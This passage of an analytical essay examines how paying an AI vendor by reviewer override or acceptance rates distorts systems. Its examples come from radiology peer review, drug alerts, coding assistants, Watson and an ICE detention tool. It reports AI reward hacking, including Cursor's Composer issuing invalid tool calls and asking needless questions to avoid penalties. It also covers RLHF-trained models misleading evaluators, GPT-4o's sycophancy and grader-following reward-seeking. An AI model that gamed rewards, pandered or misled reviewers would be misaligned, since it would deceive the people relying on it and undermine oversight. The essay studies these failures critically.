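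This sixfold difference is what one would expect if seeing a colleague's conclusion makes people less likely to disagree with it. But there are only five studies, the 95% confidence interval for the blinded rate runs from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the blinded studies may have included sicker patients. I would put more weight on the direction of the difference than on its size. Even the unblinded rate of 2.0% is about 14 times the rate of major discrepancies in the later vRad study, although the scans and the definitions of "major" differ.

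A second reader's knowledge can also have the opposite effect, making them more likely to see a problem. Harvey and colleagues had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had since shown up on a mammogram. Radiologists who didn't know about the cancer saw signs of it in 41% of cases, compared with 75% for those who did.

### How radiologists score each other

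The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs RADPEER, the most common programme in North America for checking radiologists' work. A radiologist who is reading a new scan often looks at the patient's earlier ones for comparison. RADPEER uses this moment to collect an opinion on the earlier report. The current scale, set out in ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, has three levels:

- **1:** the reviewer agrees with the report.
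- **2:** the first radiologist missed something, but understandably.
- **3:** the first radiologist missed something that radiologists should catch most of the time.

Reviewers add an "a" to a 2 or a 3 if the discrepancy is unlikely to matter clinically, and a "b" if it is likely to. Older versions also had a 4, for something a radiologist should almost always catch.

O'Keeffe and colleagues tried a version of this at a group of outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, using software that picked cases at random. Davis worked for the company that made the software. Reviewers agreed with the earlier report in 99.1% of 1,705 cases and found a discrepancy in 12, or 0.7%. Earlier studies using the same scale found discrepancy rates of 2.9% to 4.4%. These reviewers could see a later scan of the same patient, an advantage that a triage nurse lacks.

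The clinics' results partly support the explanation that most scans are normal. None of the 385 mammograms had a discrepancy, and most mammograms are screening tests of healthy women. But it is hard to treat the scores as a measure of accuracy, because radiologists left 24% of the 2,241 assigned reviews undone. One reviewer skipped 74% of theirs. Some reviews were skipped because old images were missing from the system, but a busy reviewer could also put off a difficult case.

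Reviewers also differ in what they are willing to call a discrepancy. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite an institution where individual radiologists' rates of giving a 2 ranged from 0% to 7.3%. If nurses varied as much, the imaginary vendor's fee could differ by $14,600 a month depending on who was on duty. In another study, reviewers had scored some reports as 1 while criticising them in the comments. And when several specialists scored the same 25 serious discrepancies, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with kappa values between 0.11 and 0.20. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

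Radiologists may also give a 1 to avoid hurting a colleague with a poor score. Jennifer Broder, who oversaw radiology quality and safety at Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, noticed mistakes in her own reports that no reviewer had pointed out. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), she says that some radiologists skip cases with significant errors because they don't want to submit a poor score. She says this results in "data that shows everyone is doing great".

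### What happened when departments dropped the scores

In April 2017 Lahey replaced scored review with a system called peer learning. Radiologists submit cases they think others could learn from, including good work, called "great calls". Nobody gets a score, the cases are anonymous at conferences, and the department doesn't use them to evaluate anyone.

In the ten months before the change, radiologists submitted 4,396 scored reviews and reported 64 discrepancies, according to RSNA's *Peer Learning*. In the ten months after, they reported 488 discrepancies and 396 great calls.

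This is better evidence of under-reporting than the comparison between vRad and the research studies. The same department was presumably reading much the same mix of scans, so sicker patients probably don't explain a more than sevenfold rise. The true error rate is still unknown, because radiologists could now submit any case that struck them, and some may have looked harder because they found the discussions useful. But the scored reviews had left out many discrepancies that radiologists were able to find.

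*Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports an even larger change at a hospital network in Philadelphia, from five discrepancies in a year of scored review to 416 in a year of peer learning. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because the five include only discrepancies above a threshold of clinical significance, while the 416 include minor matters and 146 great calls. The other 270 cases are still far more than five, but the two counts are not directly comparable.

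The radiologists in Philadelphia supported the change but worried that the department would use the new data to judge them. The old system had produced too few discrepancies for that, but the new one produced enough to make it a risk. The head of the department had to promise not to calculate error rates from the discrepancies. Lee and colleagues point out that the submissions aren't a random sample anyway.

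Scored review also seems to have been poor at finding weak radiologists. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that it very rarely identified one. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a similar scale for its own teleradiologists. After one of them misread a patient's scan, the VA inspector general's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's National Teleradiology Program* (2025) found that the radiologist's routine reviews for the preceding months had identified no deficiencies. Those results may have been fair, since good radiologists misread scans too.

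Peer learning has since spread widely. In a survey of more than 1,000 ACR members, 53% said they used it, according to RSNA's *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe*. But ACR's *RADPEER* page announces a replacement, RADPEER QI, that keeps scored review and combines it with peer learning.

An AI system's override rate should be more complete than a radiology discrepancy rate in two respects. A nurse who changes a triage system's draft has no colleague to protect, so politeness probably matters much less. The hospital's software also records each change automatically, whereas vRad's clients have to file a request. But a nurse who sees the draft first is in the same position as the unblinded radiologist, and she still has to notice the error.

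### Alerts that doctors usually override

Radiologists rarely record a disagreement, whereas doctors usually dismiss the warnings they get when ordering drugs on a computer. Hospital software issues these warnings when a prescription looks dangerous, for example because the patient has an allergy or the dose is too high. Many of the warnings come from fixed rules, not AI, but the payment question is the same.

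*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. A vendor charged for each override would do very badly at those rates. Whether it would deserve that depends on how many of the overrides were right, and the share that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies.

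The formula still works if an "error" is an alert that the doctor ought to dismiss. Overriding such an alert counts as a catch, and overriding a useful one counts as a mistake. The estimates in the table are each override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the reviewers did not consider appropriate. They are rough because reviewers in most of the studies judged only a sample of overrides.

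| Alerts | Doctors overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, intensive care, first study | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10% |
| Dose, intensive care, second study | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68.2% | 19% |
| Drugs and kidney function, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% |

The first two rows come from studies by Wong and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues. Both studies covered intensive care during overlapping periods. Their override rates are less than four points apart, so an override charge would have cost a vendor nearly the same in both. But nearly all of the overrides in the first study were appropriate, compared with fewer than half in the second.

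*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. A review of 289 of these overrides found only 85 appropriate. A vendor charged for each override would have paid for 78 of every 100 alerts, and if the reviewed sample was typical, doctors should have followed about 55 of those 78. Removing the alerts would have saved the vendor money and made some patients less safe.

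The figures for drug interactions need more caution because *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* took its 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts. They may have had worse judgment than their colleagues, or may just have seen more useless warnings.

An override can also be appropriate when the alert was correct. According to Poly and colleagues, one of the most common reasons for an override was "will monitor". A doctor may know that two drugs interact, decide that the patient needs both, and order extra blood tests. In that case both the alert and the override are correct, and the alert may even have prompted the tests. The vendor would still pay for the override under an override charge, which is a good reason not to charge for every dismissed alert as if it were a failure.

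The alerts doctors accept are not necessarily good ones. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors had overridden 200 of these alerts and let 182 stand. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 that doctors let stand, the other 154 were irrelevant, and an acceptance rate would have counted them as successes.

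## Choosing which outputs get judged

Reviewers can only override outputs they see, and the vendor often decides which outputs those are. Suppose 1,500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients arrive with vague complaints such as dizziness, and nurses change 600 of the drafts for these patients but only 400 of the other 8,500. If the vendor sets the system to leave the form blank for vague complaints, the override rate falls from 10% to 4.7% and the monthly fee rises from $80,000 to $92,000. The system is no better at triage, and nurses now have to assess 1,500 patients from scratch, including 900 whose drafts they would have accepted.

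Doctors and charities paid by results can similarly prefer patients and clients who are likely to do well anyway. An AI vendor can also split the work into small pieces that give reviewers little to object to, or let its system produce outputs that are not counted.

The best-documented examples come from coding assistants, AI tools that suggest code as a programmer types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or ignores it and keeps typing. The companies that make these tools trained or tuned them on acceptance, but no contract tied the companies' pay to acceptance rates. Their experience is therefore good evidence of what happens to a product when engineers try to raise acceptance, but weaker evidence of what a vendor would do if it were paid for acceptance.

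### Why coding tools aimed for acceptance

The companies had a sensible reason to choose this target. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched survey answers from 2,047 GitHub Copilot users with their usage records. The share of suggestions that a user accepted, 27% on average, predicted how productive the user felt better than any other measure, including whether the accepted code was still there up to ten minutes later. The correlation was only 0.24, though, and developers can misjudge their own productivity. A 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, cited in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), found that experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools thought they were 20% faster when they were actually about 20% slower.

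Copilot was already selective about when it made suggestions in 2022. That year a programmer, Parth Thakkar, reverse-engineered its software and found a formula that scored each moment using 11 facts, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot didn't request a suggestion. GitHub (2023) later announced that a small model of this kind had cut unwanted suggestions by 4.5%, which improved acceptance rates.

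### Cursor's 25% threshold

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained Tab to suggest nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. Cursor used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries different outputs, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The rewards came from real users. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

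To illustrate the method, they give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case. The threshold depends only on the rewards. If an acceptance earned 0.25 and a rejection earned −0.75, it would be 75%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

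The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Both changes are relative. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

A filter could have achieved almost all of this without improving any suggestions. Removing 21 of every 100 suggestions raises the accept rate by 27% if users would have rejected all 21. Tab may instead have become better at predicting code while dropping some suggestions that users wanted. The two percentages fit either explanation.

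### When showing less is an improvement

Cursor's result was probably good for programmers, because a bad suggestion interrupts them, while a missing one does little harm. Jackson and colleagues also point out that sometimes nobody could predict the next edit, even with perfect knowledge of the code so far, and in those cases the system should show nothing.

One way to tell improvement from avoidance is to check whether people still accept as much in total. GitHub published the necessary figures for three 2025 releases of next edit suggestions, its equivalent of Tab. The last column of this table combines the changes in the first two.

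| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | about +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

The April release is the only clear case of a tool that helped more often. GitHub designed the May release to make fewer suggestions after developers complained of too many, and developers accepted as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions. The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but it was the only one in which the number of accepted suggestions fell. It was also faster, so users may well have preferred it, but a buyer who looked only at the acceptance rate would have ranked it above the April release.

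Cursor's Bugbot, which looks for bugs in proposed code changes, passes the same check. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, programmers went from fixing about 52% of the bugs it reported to fixing over 70%, while the number of fixed bugs per proposed change more than doubled. The fix rate alone would have been weaker evidence. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, ranks Bugbot first among six AI reviewers by this rate, at 78%, but each tool chooses which bugs to report, so one that reported only the most obvious bugs could score very well.

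Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, offer a better standard, which is whether a suggestion saves the programmer time. Suppose it takes V seconds to check a suggestion, L to wait for it, E to edit it after accepting, and W to write the code without help. Showing the suggestion takes V + L + pE + (1 − p)W seconds on average, and hiding it takes W. In this simplified version of their result, showing it saves time only if:

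p > (V + L)/(W − E)

Suppose a suggestion appears without delay and takes 5 seconds to check and 10 to edit, while writing the same thing from scratch takes 30. Showing it then saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. If writing takes two minutes, that threshold drops to under 5%. A suggestion that will probably be rejected is therefore still worth showing when it might save a lot of work, and a tool with one fixed threshold will hide some of its most valuable suggestions.

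Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well, so they predicted acceptance instead, using records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. They estimated that a filter could hide 52.9% of suggestions, and that programmers would have rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. This sounds nearly harmless. But the remaining 8.7% comes to 4.6 of every 100 original suggestions, and programmers had accepted only 22.5 of every 100, so the filter would discard a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. The acceptance rate would still rise from 22.5% to 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues put it at 45.6%, which they expect is too high. Their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

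The software company JetBrains tested filters on live users and may have seen the same trade-off. De Moor and colleagues report that acceptance rates rose by between 33% and 48% across three programming languages, while the share of code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14%. The fall wasn't statistically significant and could be due to chance, but tests on past data also suggested a fall.

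Some rises in acceptance are too large to come only from filtering out suggestions that users would have rejected. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, report an increase from 18.4% to 34.2% after their filter suppressed about 35% of requests. Even if users would have rejected every suppressed suggestion, the rate would have reached only 28.3%. The study compared periods before and after the filter was introduced and had nine active developers, so they may have been doing different work in the second period. They may also have paid more attention to suggestions once they saw fewer of them.

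A tool may often show nothing for reasons other than avoiding rejection. GitHub first trained its model for next edit suggestions on finished code changes from its own staff. The model tended not to change unfinished code and often did nothing, because the training data showed how code looks after review instead of how people write it. It performed worse than an ordinary language model.

### Small, safe pieces

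A long suggestion gives the programmer more to object to. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right. All five are right 59% of the time. If the tool instead shows the lines one at a time, and the programmer corrects any mistake before the next line appears, the acceptance rate is 90%. The tool is no more accurate, and the programmer has to make five decisions instead of one.

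Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts acceptance would favour such fragments. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used the model to select the piece it predicted programmers were most likely to accept. When the model was also given the first few lines of the solution, it selected a piece that ended within the first fifth of the available code in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it selected a single token, which is a word or part of one. All the pieces came from correct solutions, so errors in the longer ones can't explain the preference for short ones. The preference disappeared when the model was given only the problem's description. It may also partly reflect the kinds of suggestions Copilot tends to show, since the model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown.

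According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". It added other targets, including accepted and retained characters, which measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code. A one-word suggestion adds little to this total, and code that the programmer accepts and then deletes adds nothing. GitHub reports that its new model raised this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

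The new measure fixes the problem of tiny suggestions, but text can stay in a file without being useful or correct. GitHub also found that an early version of the model, after reinforcement learning, wrote overlong completions with too many comments (notes in code that computers ignore), so it penalised unnecessary commentary.

Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, proposed a measure that also counts the suggestions a tool doesn't make. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, divides the characters that users accept by the number of opportunities, meaning all the moments when the tool could have suggested something. Suppose each of two tools gets 100 opportunities:

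| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 80 | 40 |
| Suggestions accepted | 24 | 20 |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 40 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |
| Accepted characters per opportunity | 9.6 | 4.0 |

Tool B has the better acceptance rate, but Tool A writes more than twice as much of the code. Nick accused rivals of raising their acceptance rates by never making suggestions in the middle of a line. About a third of opportunities arose there, and users were harder to please. The accusation came from a competitor, but the method would work. Nick also says nobody can game characters per opportunity, which seems too strong because a tool could pad its suggestions with comments that programmers don't bother to delete.

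### Outputs outside the count

Cursor's Composer, a coding agent, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trained it on real users' reactions, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. Twice, Composer got better at avoiding penalties without getting better at its tasks.

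The first problem involved tool calls, the formatted instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so those calls never earned a negative reward. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The training process can explain this behavior without any intention on Composer's part, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as something Composer figured out and did deliberately. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at some task. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls receive no penalty, so they become more common by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. They then count as failures,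 so a real attempt scores better on average because it has some chance of success.

The second problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a question contains none. This was harder to fix because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, so penalising every question would have encouraged Composer to edit code before it knew what the user wanted. But under Cursor's original reward, asking never became worse than editing, however often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing. It hasn't published the new formula.

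Outputs can also go uncounted when no one has an incentive to exclude them. Copilot's agent edits files directly, with no suggestion for the programmer to accept, so GitHub counts these edits as lines added but not as lines suggested. As programmers hand more work to agents, an acceptance rate based on suggestions covers less of what the AI does.

### A vendor that sets its own threshold

Cursor's threshold calculation also works for dollars. Under the hospital's clause, a draft with a 95% chance of acceptance costs the vendor $1 on average, because there is a 5% chance of losing $20, while a blank form costs it nothing. The clause gives the vendor no financial reason to show any draft that a nurse might change, and the hospital would have to pay the full $100,000 for a month of blank forms. The hospital would presumably cancel the contract long before that, so the vendor's incentive is to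 withhold as many risky drafts as the hospital will tolerate.

Now suppose the hospital pays $10 for each accepted draft and deducts $10 for each changed one. As long as the system drafts a level for everyone, the vendor earns the same as before. If nurses see all 10,000 drafts and change 1,000, it still earns $80,000. But the vendor's incentive to keep drafting for everyone is very different, because a blank form now earns nothing. The vendor gains from showing any draft with more than a 50% chance of acceptance.

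Someone also has to set the threshold. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, found that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough". The company notes in *Windsurf Tab v2* that it could have raised its accept rate artificially by making fewer predictions. It held the frequency of predictions constant while improving the model, then let users choose how readily the model should make suggestions. A hospital could ask for the same control, but it would need to know how each setting affects patients as well as nurses' workload.

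Some blank forms would be good for patients, because a nurse can't be misled by a draft she never sees, and some drafts are likely to be wrong. But a triage nurse has to assign a level with or without a draft, so withholding one creates more work for her than a missing suggestion does for a programmer. She may also most want a second opinion on the patients whose drafts are most likely to be changed.

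The largest difference from the coding examples is the vendor's incentive to fix the problem. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code and had good reason to act when the number fell, because people use a coding agent to get code written. At the hospital, a similar drift towards blank forms would raise the vendor's fee. This drift could happen without anyone at the vendor intending it, if the vendor trained its system on nurses' changes and left the blank forms out of the data.

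The hospital can easily count the blank forms, but it can't tell from the count whether the system withheld a draft because the draft was probably wrong or because a nurse would probably have changed it even though it was right.

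## Predicting the reviewer instead of the truth

A hospital can forbid blank forms, but the vendor still decides what goes in each draft. If every override costs the vendor $20, the most profitable draft is the one the nurse is most likely to accept, which isn't always the one most likely to be right. Decades ago, economists modeled how this kind of incentive affects the advice employees give their bosses.

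### Prendergast's yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast explained in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) why employees echo their bosses. In his account, this happens when a firm wants its employees to work hard but can check their answers only against the boss's opinion, even if the boss isn't vain and the employees aren't timid.

Robin Hanson describes the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. Suppose a firm needs to know the best thickness for a part. An engineer can estimate it more accurately by running more tests, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the firm can only pay the engineer for coming close to the boss's figure. This still encourages testing, because both estimates centre on the truth, so a more accurate engineer will usually land closer to the boss's figure.

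The problem arises when the engineer can find out what the boss thinks. Suppose the tests point to 100 millimetres, and there is a rumour that the boss favours 112. The tests are typically off by 5 millimetres (one standard deviation), the boss's estimate is typically off by 10, and the rumour typically differs from the boss's real opinion by 5. If these errors are independent and there is no other information, the best estimate of the right thickness puts five-sixths of the weight on the tests and one-sixth on the rumour, which gives 102. The best prediction of the boss's opinion reverses those weights and gives 110. An engineer who earns more for matching the boss's opinion more closely will report 110.

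The rumour also makes the tests less worth running. Using only the rumour, the engineer's expected squared distance from the boss's figure is 25. Adding the tests reduces it by only a sixth, to about 21.

The firm therefore faces a trade-off between effort and honesty. Paying for agreement gets employees to run the tests but also to slant the report, while a flat salary gives them no reason to do either. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best without incentive pay, to keep its employees honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to lead to more centralised decisions. Unlike the effect of noise in Holmström's formula, these losses arise even if employees don't mind risk.

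Some deference to the boss is sensible. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a superior's instruction carries information, which is why the honest estimate above is 102 and not 100. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) prove in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a better-designed contract can avoid the trade-off in this kind of setting and get both effort and truthful reports. A flat charge for each override is a much cruder contract than theirs.

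Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the last moment, whereas real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. Hanson suspects these bosses want to show dominance, or to impress their own superiors with a team that agrees. This is a fair objection to the model as an account of office life, but it also suggests keeping the reviewer's opinion secret as a remedy.

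### When the subordinate is a trained model

Secrecy helps less against a trained model. A nurse can withhold her opinion of today's patient until the draft appears, but the vendor may have records of how she and her colleagues judged the last 100,000. The model can use these records to predict her opinion, just as the engineer could use the rumour to predict the boss's, and the records can be far more precise. If the rumour in the thickness example were typically only 1 millimetre away from the boss's opinion, the engineer's tests would get less than 1% of the weight in the best-paid report.

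The vendor's engineers can train the model to produce the kind of draft that nurses have accepted, much as Cursor trained its Tab feature on programmers' acceptances. If the nurses' decisions depend partly on habit, the model will reproduce those habits along with their medical judgment. This can happen without the model having any wish to please and without anyone at the vendor knowing what the habits are, so the vendor could sincerely deny that it panders to nurses.

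### Two possible diagnoses

Suppose a patient has either condition A or condition B, and an AI system puts the chances at 70% for A and 30% for B. The doctor reviewing the system's draft diagnosis leans towards B. She would accept a draft diagnosis of B 80% of the time, but a draft diagnosis of A only 50% of the time. Assume for now that her leaning gives no information about the patient that the system hasn't already taken into account, and that if she rejects one diagnosis she records the other.

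| | System proposes A | System proposes B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the draft is right | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that the doctor accepts it | 50% | 80% |
| Expected charge to the vendor at $20 per override | $10 | $4 |
| Chance that the final diagnosis is right | 50% | 38% |

The vendor earns $6 more per patient by proposing the diagnosis that is probably wrong. Over 1,000 such patients, the override rate falls from 50% to 20%, while wrong final diagnoses rise from 500 to 620.

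An adviser may pander like this even without being paid for acceptance. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests, except that he ignores the value she would get from rejecting every project. When rejecting them all is moderately attractive to her, he favours projects that look better, even when another would benefit them both more. An override charge adds a financial motive to pander.

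The assumption about the doctor's leaning matters because she may have noticed something that isn't in the system's input. Suppose she leans towards the right diagnosis in a share q of such cases, and her errors are independent of the system's. If she leans towards B, the odds of A against B become 7(1 − q) to 3q, so B is the likelier diagnosis when q is above 70%. If she is right 80% of the time, B is 63% likely, and a system given her leaning would be correct to propose B.

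Even then, the doctor loses an independent second opinion if the system repeats her own. Suppose two diagnoses start equally likely, and two independent judges, each right 70% of the time, both choose B. B is then 84% likely. If the second judge copied the first, B is only 70% likely, but the doctor sees the same two votes.

### Watson and the tumour boards

Researchers often judged Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that proposed cancer treatments, by how well it agreed with hospital specialists. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* justifies this measure on the grounds that agreement with experts would reassure clinicians.

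The definition of agreement was fairly generous. Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", as Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies of 2,463 patients and counted the specialists as agreeing if their choice fell into either of the first two groups. The definition can change the agreement rate a lot. For another system, Lung Cancer Assistant, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a rate of 57% for exact matches and 79% when partial matches are included.

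Agreement also varied by country. For breast cancer, *Differential impact* cites agreement rates of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. Disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, and those in China came mainly from economic constraints. A doctor who rejects a drug because the patient can't afford it may have no medical objection to the recommendation. But at $20 per override, 1,000 breast cancer patients would have cost the vendor $1,400 at the Indian rate and $4,800 at the Thai rate.

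IBM could have raised the Thai rate by adding local guidelines and prices, which would have made the product more useful in Thailand. It could also have done so by never mentioning treatments that Thai doctors seldom use, even ones they should use more.

These studies compare Watson's choices with doctors' choices, so they don't show whether IBM adjusted Watson to agree with doctors, or whether patients did better when the two agreed. They do show how readily people treat agreement as a sign of quality, which might lead them to write it into a contract.

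### A detention tool that moved towards its users

Better evidence of officials changing a system to reduce overrides comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants. In 2012 ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), software that scores how dangerous people in its custody are and how likely they are to abscond, then recommends whether to detain them. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the software's purpose was to curb detention. Officers could record an objection to a recommendation, and supervisors could override the recommendation.

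Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the software. Officers mostly objected when the software was lenient. Under version 2.3, in use around the 2012 election, they disagreed with 32.6% of low security-risk ratings and 17.8% of high ones. Under version 6.3, in use before the 2016 election, they disagreed with 20.3% of low ratings and 1.7% of high ones.

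In January 2014, ICE headquarters told its field offices that it was changing the scoring. The change was meant to bring a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new version put more weight on criminal records, so fewer people got a low security-risk score.

The memo is direct evidence of why ICE made that change, although it also mentions bringing the scores into line with the agency's priorities. It doesn't show that the change caused the later fall in objections. Objections had already fallen from 30% to a little over 15% under version 2.3, while the scoring stayed the same. Officers may have got used to the software, or the mix of cases may have changed.

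The next big revision, in February 2015, followed new enforcement priorities from President Obama. It ruled out release for several groups of migrants, but it also stopped most minor traffic offences from raising a person's danger score. The second change is hard to explain as an attempt to satisfy officers who wanted more detention.

Some objections had little to do with the migrants' risk. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over the 44 days around the endorsement, officers objected to 26% of low security-risk ratings. On the two days after it, they objected to 43.5% and 53.1%, although the software hadn't changed. A vendor that had to pay for each objection would have lost money because of the endorsement.

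ICE later went much further. The Intercept (2020) reports that the agency removed the option to recommend bond in 2015 and also removed the option to recommend release, so the system could only recommend detention. An officer who always preferred detention would never need to override it. But The Intercept connects the system's use with the Trump administration's immigration policy, and we need not assume that anyone removed these options to reduce overrides.

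No vendor's pay depended on the override rate in this case. Koulish and Calvo also didn't check what released migrants went on to do, so their study can't show whether the officers or the software judged risk better. They argue that the 2015 version lost its ability to measure risk because it replaced factors such as community ties with policy categories such as how recently someone had entered the country. The case is good evidence that an organisation may respond to overrides by changing the system to agree more with its users, even when the system was originally meant to restrain them.

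### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. The first model thus learns what people would approve of, which may differ from what is true.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators only three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories or solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they judged correct, rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

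Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, this training did not improve the model's explanations, and unconvinced evaluators often chose "unsure". A vendor paid for acceptance could lose money by improving its system's accuracy in this way.

These experiments used models that are now old, and the main result for the stories may come from faults in the setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers didn't receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

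When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little. They corrected only one of the original experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so their results don't refute the whole study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

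In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began to roll back the update three days later.

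The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Still, under an acceptance clause based on the trial, OpenAI would probably have earned more for the update it had to withdraw.

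### Models that follow their grader

A model trained on approval may produce whatever has pleased people before. It may also form beliefs about how its answers are scored and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second behavior reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader (the automated process that scores it) behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards that behavior.

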